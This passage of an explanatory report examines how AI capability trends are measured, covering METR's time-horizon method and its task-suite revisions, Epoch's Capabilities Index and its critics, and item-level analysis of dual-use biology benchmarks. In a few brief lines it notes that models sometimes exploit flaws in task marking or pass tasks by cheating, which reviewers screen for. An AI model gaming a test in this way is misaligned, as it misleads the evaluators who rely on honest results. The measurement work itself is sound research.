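Next, the AI model attempts each task six to eight times. It works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and proceed in steps, and METR adjusts the scaffold beforehand on a separate small set of tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

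P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here P is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The fit gives each model a slope β and a horizon h, the task length at which P is one half. For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 should pass 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be 6 minutes.

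METR gives similar tasks less weight in the fit, so that a family of 20 variations on one problem doesn't dominate it. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

### Why human time was meant to outlast the tasks

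The formula is the item response model from the first section, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Analysts usually infer difficulties from the test-takers' results, so they have to link a new test to the old one. METR instead bases each task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it. A new task's position on the scale is therefore known before any model attempts it, and METR could in principle replace every task without re-running any old models.

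A large part of the appeal of METR's method was that it used human working time, which has no maximum and lets analysts compare results from different tests. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that forecasters can't extrapolate benchmark scores to the models of 2035, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough for those models.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans works only if tasks of the same human length are about equally hard for AI models, which is not true across different kinds of work. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warned that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and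 concluded that the horizons summarise performance on that benchmark only, because they depend on the choice of human baseline and the type of task. Human time can therefore keep a series comparable across a change of tasks only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. The move from suite 1.0 to suite 1.1 gave METR a chance to see how close the resemblance has to be.

### From suite 1.0 to suite 1.1

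Suite 1.0 had 170 tasks. METR removed 15 of them, changed 53 and added 73 from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and changes addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to pass by cheating. About 100 tasks were left unchanged.

The main gain was in tasks of eight hours or more, which rose in number from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. The upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and METR had estimated the lengths of the other 26. In suite 1.0, people had completed 6 of the 14 long tasks under timed conditions.

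METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, because they predate the way current models call tools. METR left out others because they had been far behind the best models when they came out and were unlikely to affect the trend. It ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew both models. If METR had finished the new suite a little later, it could not have run that version of GPT-4, the oldest model it measured on both suites.

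METR's announcement lists both values for seven models:

| Model | Horizon on suite 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon on suite 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

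Most of the new values lie inside the old confidence intervals, which are wide. The changes still follow a pattern, with estimates falling for both older models and rising for all five newer ones. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's on suite 1.0, but the two are level on suite 1.1, so the apparent progress during 2023 disappeared.

This pattern made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell 21%, from 165 days to 131. That means about 26% more doublings a year (2.8 instead of 2.2), though METR described progress as 20% more rapid. At the new rate, horizons become 6.9 times longer each year instead of 4.6 times.

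The two trends come from different sets of models, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. A line through the seven models in the table gives a doubling time of about 172 days with the old values and 137 with the new ones, again a fall of about a fifth. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better and accepts a slight change in what the series measures. It also points out that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

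### Testing the software change separately

METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria (minutes) | Old tasks, Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
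| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Two horizons rose and three fell. When METR compared the models' scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. METR then ran three of the five models on the new tasks with both programs and found almost no difference. For example, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

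METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes, and the results mostly support this. The best evidence may be the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which METR ran on the new tasks with the old software. Its time horizon fell by 35%, which must have been due to the tasks or to chance. But the software can matter a lot for a single model. GPT-4o lost about a third of its horizon on the old tasks when only the software changed, about as much as that GPT-4 version lost when the tasks changed.

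### The early models that nobody re-ran

METR's long-run trend still begins with GPT-2. METR joined the suite 1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the suite 1.1 values for later models without adjustment. The joined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original trend, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

Both trends start from the same three values, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Keeping those values assumes that the three models would have scored the same on suite 1.1, but the horizons of the two oldest models that METR did re-run fell by 35% and 57%. Joining the old and new values also distorts the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On suite 1.0, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 36 seconds, and the March 2023 GPT-4 had one 9 times as long. In the joined series, GPT-4's horizon is less than 6 times as long, only because its value changed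 while GPT-3.5's stayed the same.

The effect of a task-suite change on the doubling time can be estimated from the first and last points in the series. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. That is 13.2 doublings in 81 months, or one every 6.1 months. If GPT-2's horizon were half as long, a change similar to those for the GPT-4 versions, the doubling time would be 5.7 months.

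Among the seven models in the table above, each doubling on suite 1.0 corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on suite 1.1. A less favourable assumption is that this ratio holds all the way down to GPT-2. The correction would then be larger, with a GPT-2 horizon of about 0.3 seconds and a doubling time of about 5 months. This extrapolates far below GPT-4, the weakest model in the table, so it is closer to an outer limit than to an estimate. The ratio is also probably lower among the earliest models, because their horizons depend mainly on the very short SWAA tasks, and every task METR added came from HCAST.

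METR's January note argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, since the slope of the trend is similar either way. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the end point, those values give doubling times of 5.3 and 6.4 months. These are close enough to show that horizons have grown exponentially for years, but the gap between them is too large to tell whether growth sped up by a fifth, the size of the difference between the suites.

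### The ceiling of suite 1.1

When METR introduced Suite 1.1, the newest models could already do all but a few of its tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in its calculations. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated and did not take the specific number literally.

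The mistake shows why estimates become less reliable as models approach the limit of what a suite can measure. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. The effect was greatest for the newest models, at up to 20%, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. With so little data on long tasks, the point where a strong model's curve falls to 50% depends heavily on the slope.

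Failures on easy tasks can raise a strong model's horizon. METR demonstrated this in a March 2026 note by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few careless failures on short tasks make the curve shallower, so it falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length.

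Time-horizon estimates can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most when it was written, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train for anyway.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Human time has no upper limit, but every set of tasks has a longest task, so METR could continue the scale only by building longer tasks and finding out how long people need for them.

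### How far the levels and the trend can be trusted

The March note works through other reasonable ways to analyse the suite 1.1 results. Most of them shorten the horizons of recent models, and they affect Opus 4.6 most because it is closest to the ceiling:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Other shapes for the success curve | Up to about 35% shorter |
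| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | About 10–15% shorter |
| Correction for errors in the task lengths | About 25–40% shorter, but very uncertain |

People vary so much in speed that only 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and only 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that pass them. To estimate the correction for these errors, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured the change in horizons and extrapolated back to zero noise. The note stresses that this method is rough and doesn't rule out any reduction in the horizons from 0 to 60%.

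Leaks could have inflated some scores, since 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Most models have similar horizons with and without the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is the exception, almost entirely because it did much better than Opus 4.5 on four public RE-Bench tasks. Its scores may well be genuine, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at similar optimisation problems. Even so, including the public tasks makes recent progress look faster. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and has about 2.4 times its horizon on the full suite, but only about 1.4 times on the private tasks alone.

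None of these choices moves the estimates outside METR's confidence intervals, and according to the note, task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty. The January revision supports that view, since a partial change of tasks shifted the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the scale's underlying assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' successes as well as from its length, and fitted a flexible curve in place of the straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was barely harder for the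 models than a 2-minute one.

Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always mean equal progress. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Their approach did better than a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it better described models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

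Both versions of GPT-4 fall in that range, which may help explain why their estimates changed so much in January. Where difficulty hardly changes with task length, a model's success rate hardly changes either, so changing a few tasks can shift the point where the curve crosses 50% by several minutes. The fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect very little difference in ability. It still has its full effect on the doubling time, because every halving has the same weight in the trend line.

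In the same study, Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to human time. After they rescaled the points to fit METR's axis, these almost coincided with METR's published horizons. The chart therefore seems to track a general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The human times have other weaknesses. For example, METR leaves out failed attempts, although a failed attempt of ten hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series with failed attempts and other uncertainties included. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time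 changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The trend can be steady even when the levels are this uncertain because it depends on ratios. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The trend changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that this could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the published data can't rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. According to METR's January note, a consistent error in estimating the length of long tasks that nobody has timed could similarly misrepresent how much progress sped up in 2025.

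An error in the estimated length of the longest tasks matters more over short periods. If those estimates are off by a factor of two and the estimates for the shortest tasks are accurate, the error adds or removes one doubling. That is about 8% of the 13 doublings since GPT-2, but a third of the progress measured over a single year with three doublings.

ErnestScribbler's result also doesn't conflict with the 21% drop in January, because ErnestScribbler varied the human times and kept the tasks, while METR replaced many of the tasks. Mistakes in timing people barely affect the long-run doubling time, but the recent doubling time is sensitive to which tasks METR includes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four growth curves that fit the suite 1.1 data equally well and then diverge sharply, so even a settled past trend would not determine future growth.

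### The second-generation tasks of November 2026

METR moved beyond the 16-hour limit on 20 November 2026 with a second generation of tasks, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite.

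The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than the 131 days estimated with Suite 1.1 for models released since 2023, but longer than the 89 days estimated for those released since 2024. A fair comparison would need to use the same models and the same period for both sets of tasks.

Joining the new tasks to the old ones is harder than the January revision was, because the new tasks extend the scale into a range where METR had no data. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty might not hold for longer tasks. If the relationship is flat between, say, 30 and 100 hours, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, a model that improves slightly could appear to triple its horizon. If it is unusually steep there, real progress would look like no progress. METR could detect either problem by estimating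 difficulty from the models' results, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but a straight-line fit would hide both.

Human times are also hardest to obtain for these tasks. A 100-hour task takes one person two and a half working weeks, and METR would want several people to finish it. If METR relies on expert estimates instead, and they are no more accurate than those in suite 1.1, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four.

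The open-ended tasks change both the kind of work and its length. In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had found earlier that models perform much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. A model may therefore fail a long, open-ended task because of its length or because of the judgement it requires. Separating these two causes would require long tasks that a program can mark and short tasks that need judgement. METR made a similar separation in January between the effects of its software and those of its tasks.

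The announcement also describes an index called MCI, which has its own modelling method. When tasks become this long, an index that estimates ability and difficulty from the models' successes and failures alone has one advantage over a time horizon, because analysts don't need to know how long a person would take. But human completion times were supposed to let METR change its tasks freely, by giving each new task a known place on the scale. Without them, analysts again need models that have been run on both the old and new tasks. For the earliest part of the series, those models are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not re-run even on suite 1.1.

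## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known index built only from models' scores. It is meant to compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark could distinguish them all. The current version combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

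### Estimating capability and difficulty together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out the method in November 2025. The method uses the two-parameter curve from item response theory and gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The researchers used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. This let them cover many more benchmarks than earlier studies of this kind, over a wider range of difficulty.

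The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth. The missing scores are tolerable as long as enough models have scores on more than one benchmark. For example, an early table from Epoch AI covers GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder problems written by mathematicians). Llama 2-7B has a score only on GSM8K, 17%. GPT-5 has scores only on the other two, 87% and 25%. GPT-4o mini has scores on GSM8K and the competition problems, so it allows an indirect comparison of the other two models. But its scores were 91% and 7%, near the top of one test and the bottom of the other, where a small error in a score causes a large error in the comparison. The index therefore also needs the other benchmarks that cover the same range of difficulty.

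The 2025 version chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, fits the same curve with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every quantity. Epoch publishes the average of each model's plausible capability values, with a 90% interval. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, so benchmarks with widely scattered scores have less influence.

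WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

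### Two fixed models and no fixed items

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. The 2025 paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch now fixes the scores of two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty intervals because they are set by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

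Epoch keeps no benchmark or question fixed and re-estimates everything whenever new data arrives, whereas Habba and colleagues froze their anchor questions. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, values can shift slightly even for models whose own data has not changed.

If an old model scores higher than expected on a newly added benchmark, its estimated capability rises. Its scores on the older benchmarks haven't changed, so those benchmarks now look harder, and the estimates for other models that did well on them rise too. Dropping a benchmark can lower estimates in the same way.

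Some past shifts in scores have been large enough to matter. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 in Epoch's early table and 147.1 in a later one, where its 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 excludes the older value. GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition, so the apparent progress from o3 to GPT-5 fell by about half, from 5.7 points to 2.9, although neither model had changed. Part of the shift may come from a change in presentation, since the early table listed o3's reasoning settings separately and the later one gives a single value.

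The two fixed models also determine the size of a point. If new results showed that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10% larger than Epoch had estimated, the lead would still equal 20 points, so all other distances on the scale would shrink. A model at 170 would fall to about 168, and a trend of 14 points a year would become 12.7. Scores well above 150 are the most sensitive to such changes, because they are extrapolated from the gap between two models released 14 months apart. Epoch plans to keep the values of 130 and 150 as it adds benchmarks, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but Epoch states in the FAQ that it may revisit them.

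The overall trend is steadier than the individual values. The 2025 study refitted the scale 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. Across these refits, the best models' rate of improvement had a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Choosing a benchmark other than WinoGrande as the fixed point also made little difference. But these tests provide little evidence about how the trend would respond to a change in what the field measures, because a random subset of benchmarks has roughly the same mix of topics as the full set.

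### Why the index needs new benchmarks on time

ECI has no maximum, but it can only place a model if some benchmarks are about the right difficulty for it. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A new model with three scores in that range, eight above it and one below it would have no index value, even if it were the most capable model so far.

A benchmark with a steep slope separates the current models well, but it can supply such scores for less time, so it needs a replacement sooner. Scores rise from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4 divided by the slope, which is 55 index points for WeirdML and 21 for ARC-AGI. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would cross WeirdML's range in about four years and ARC-AGI's in a year and a half.

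Replacement benchmarks tend to look harder than they are at first. The 2025 study attributes this to the flat lower end of the curve, where most models score when a hard benchmark is new. If a model at 150 scores 2%, for example, the benchmark's difficulty could be about 170 with a slope of 0.2, or about 189 with a slope of 0.1. Until several models do reasonably well on the benchmark, its difficulty remains uncertain, and so does the credit that the first successful model deserves.

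Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the most capable models were measured more precisely than the least capable ones, even though they are closer to the ceiling of most tests. Zhu needed a measure of quality to track the price of AI services, and built a separate capability scale from 4,605 scores of 782 models. The typical standard error was 0.084 in the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 in the least capable fifth, mainly because companies and leaderboards run the leading models on more benchmarks and rarely fill in the gaps for old or obscure models.

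This affects long-run trends because they start with the old models. The 2025 study used only data from 2023 onwards for its main results. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the estimated yearly improvement from 0.55 to 0.42 units. Progress may have been slower before 2023, but the early models have so few scores that poor measurement could explain some of the difference.

### Weighting and optimisation

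Because the index uses whole-benchmark scores, its results depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives the same questions about twice the weight, since each half counts as a full benchmark. Similarly, keeping an old test in the index beside its successor counts their shared topic twice.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a separate index for cyber-attack skills, in which Epoch faced such choices. Epoch counted the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. It counted ExploitBench as one, although it had prepared the data so that each of the 41 browser flaws could count separately. Both decisions are defensible, but different ones would have given the same results different weights. The 2025 study recommends collecting results for individual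 questions to remove this problem.

Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks or publish only their best results. The 2025 study checked for this by estimating capabilities separately from recent benchmarks whose scores major developers had published and from recent benchmarks whose scores they had not. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the test was inconclusive. The ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on Zhu's scale may be the place to look, because developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on them, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

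### One dimension or several

ECI assumes that a model has one general capability, and this assumption works surprisingly well. In the 2025 study, a model's capability and a benchmark's two parameters explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The errors followed a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The study also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that a second dimension explained much of the variation in scores that general capability did not. Burnham called this dimension "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak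 vision and mathematics.

A four-axis version of the index, which outside analysts fitted in the summer of 2026, gives each model separate values for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-axis version, but it needed more data than exists. Scores filled only 6% of the table of models and benchmarks, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the analysts assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before.

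The second assumption is a problem for measuring progress because it builds some progress into the result. It matters most for the question-answering axis, since nobody had run the leading models on the tests that define it. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed some older models differently. Zhu also tried to test whether capability has one dimension or several, but found too few overlapping scores to decide. Several dimensions are probably closer to the truth, but public data can't yet support a reliable trend for each.

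### Anthropic's version

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, adapted from Epoch's method to watch for any speed-up in its models' progress. It introduced this version in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. The data covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

Only what the system card calls "a small number of overlapping evaluations and models" connects the two parts of this data. Outside models have mostly public scores, while Anthropic's models also have results on hundreds of tests that few or no other models have taken. An error in the connection could shift all of Anthropic's models equally up or down relative to everyone else's. That would not affect comparisons among Claude models, but an error that stretched the internal part of the scale would change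 the gaps between them.

Anthropic therefore says that its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's, and calls its version the AECI to avoid confusion. Even a better link would not make the two equivalent, because the benchmarks in an index determine what "capability" means in it, and Anthropic uses the ones its staff happen to track. The company calls this choice its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Outsiders can repeat the method on public scores, but they can't check the published values without the private scores.

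The system card also reports a shortage of hard tests. Anthropic had many benchmarks, but most were below Mythos Preview's level, which widened the uncertainty around its index value. This is compatible with Zhu's finding about older models. Leading models usually have more benchmark scores, but those scores add little precision when a model has surpassed most of the available tests.

### Whether the units are equal

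Epoch's FAQ describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that no measure of AI capability has equal units, and that rates of progress are therefore undefined.

Their argument starts from the fact that ranking models doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose the best models of four successive years have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring these numbers gives 1, 4, 9 and 16. The ranking is the same, but progress is steady on the first scale and speeds up on the second. To prefer one scale, an analyst needs a reason to think that a one-unit increase represents the same gain in capability at the bottom of that scale as at the top.

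ECI treats a gain near the top of a benchmark as a larger step in capability than the same gain near the middle, because it assumes an S-shaped curve between capability and score. The 2025 study also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which explained the scores about as well (87% of the variation, against 86% for the S-shaped curve). Going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but about three times as much on the S-shaped curve. The critics accept that this choice alone changes the details of the trend more than its broad shape, partly because models are tested on several benchmarks of different difficulty.

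They put more weight on the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without it, an analyst could stretch any part of the scale, bend the curves to match, and fit the scores just as well. Benchmark makers also design new tests around current models. From 2024, many new tests concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suited the reasoning models that appeared that year, so a bend in the trend could come from the tests as well as from the models. Even if the scale measured success on test questions perfectly, its relationship to useful or dangerous ability might be nonlinear and unknown.

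There is good evidence that different methods rank models similarly. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler statistical model, with equal slopes, to a separate collection of results from AI agents. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. Zhu's scale had a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's across 504 models, but some of that agreement was inevitable because Zhu used scores from Epoch's own collection.

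Zhu concludes that such agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels or increments. Six of the nine linking benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for models from different years, which could mean that answers had leaked into training data. Removing the six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the estimated fall in the price of AI at constant quality from about 59% a year to 32% when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and not statistically significant.

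Many useful comparisons don't require equal units, which is the best reply to the critics. If one company's best model reaches a level in June that another company's model reached the previous November, the lag is seven months however the scale is stretched. The date on which a freely downloadable model first matched GPT-4 doesn't depend on the units either. But the units do affect whether progress was faster between 140 and 150 than between 130 and 140, and they affect any straight-line projection into the future.

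An analyst can also link the scale to an outside measure. Nguyen and Fithian compare METR's use of human working time with the Lexile framework, which links reading ability to the difficulty of texts. Epoch's index has no such link, so it can combine many kinds of benchmark, but its numbers are harder to interpret. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. This comparison helps readers interpret a point, but it can't prove that the index's units are equal, because on METR's own scale, longer tasks are hardly any harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes.

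So the objection defeats the claim that a 10-point gain is the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, but the index can still be useful for ordering models and measuring how many months apart they are.

### What a general index says about one danger

A general index is poorly suited to tracking a specific danger. Of the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 study, only Cybench dealt directly with cyber-attacks, and none dealt with biological weapons. If a model had ten equally weighted results, one of them on Cybench, and its hacking ability were 20 points above its ability at everything else, that advantage would raise its general score by only about 2 points. This is less than the change in o3's score between Epoch's two tables. Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that highly specialised models can receive low scores despite being very capable in their field.

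Abilities tend to rise together, so a model with a general score well above its predecessors' will probably also be better at hacking or biology, and testers have good reason to examine it. A low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a developer could have trained it for one purpose, such as hacking.

Epoch also publishes indices for single fields. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch builds the mathematics and software engineering indices by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimating each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. These indices share the general index's scale but rely on fewer scores. The cyber index adds about fifteen specialised benchmarks, most of which are not in the general index.

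In June 2026 the cyber index put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Earlier comparisons had made the two models look much closer, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the top of several older tests. The gap became clear when harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out. Joining the old and new tests let the index continue the trend, but it could not have revealed the gap before these harder tests existed.

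Even this index covers only part of the danger, because its benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Attackers also have to find flaws, and Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported many more flaws in April and May 2026, but they had also started spending much more on the search, so it's unclear whether the increase came from a better model or a bigger budget.

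No value of the index marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Epoch AI notes that the index measures how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not how hard they are for people. Testers can convert a general score of 155 into an expected score on a mathematics benchmark, but they can't tell from it whether the model could help a novice grow a pathogen. To find that out, they have to use biology tasks.

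## Biology benchmarks and what their individual questions still reveal

Questions in a biology benchmark stop being informative at different times, so a benchmark whose average score has almost stopped rising can still contain questions that separate the best models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines tests of biological knowledge that could help someone develop either a medicine or a weapon. It used item response theory to identify which tasks still distinguish between models, and a taxonomy to interpret what the tasks represent. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but others still separated stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

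Part of this result was inevitable, because once models solve all the easy tasks, they can improve only on the hard ones. The more informative finding is that the hard tasks were also the ones thought to matter for misuse. That finding depends on a judgement about each task's relevance to misuse, because item response theory can show that a task is hard for models, but not that solving it would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

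### Why question-level records outlast the average

Suppose a biology test has 200 questions and every recent model solves the same 150. Last year's best model also solved 15 of the other 50, and this year's best solves 30. The score on those 50 hard questions has doubled from 30% to 60%, but the score on the whole test has risen only from 82.5% to 90%, which looks like slow progress on a nearly saturated test. In log-odds, the gain is 1.25 units on the hard questions and 0.65 on the whole test, so the overall score reflects only about half of the improvement on the hard questions.

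Easy questions add little information because testers can already predict the result. In an item response model, the information from one question is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's slope and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, a question that the model has an even chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information. A question that it answers correctly 98% of the time provides about 0.02, so it takes about 13 of these to provide as much information as one even-chance question.

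If the testers recorded which questions each model solved, they can drop the 150 easy questions and carry the 50 hard ones into a new test as anchor items. They can also look up how last year's model did on those 50. They can't do this with only an average of 82.5%, which doesn't show which questions the model missed. METR could not re-run some of its early models on new tasks, but a model that its developer has withdrawn can still help link two tests if its old answers cover the anchor items.

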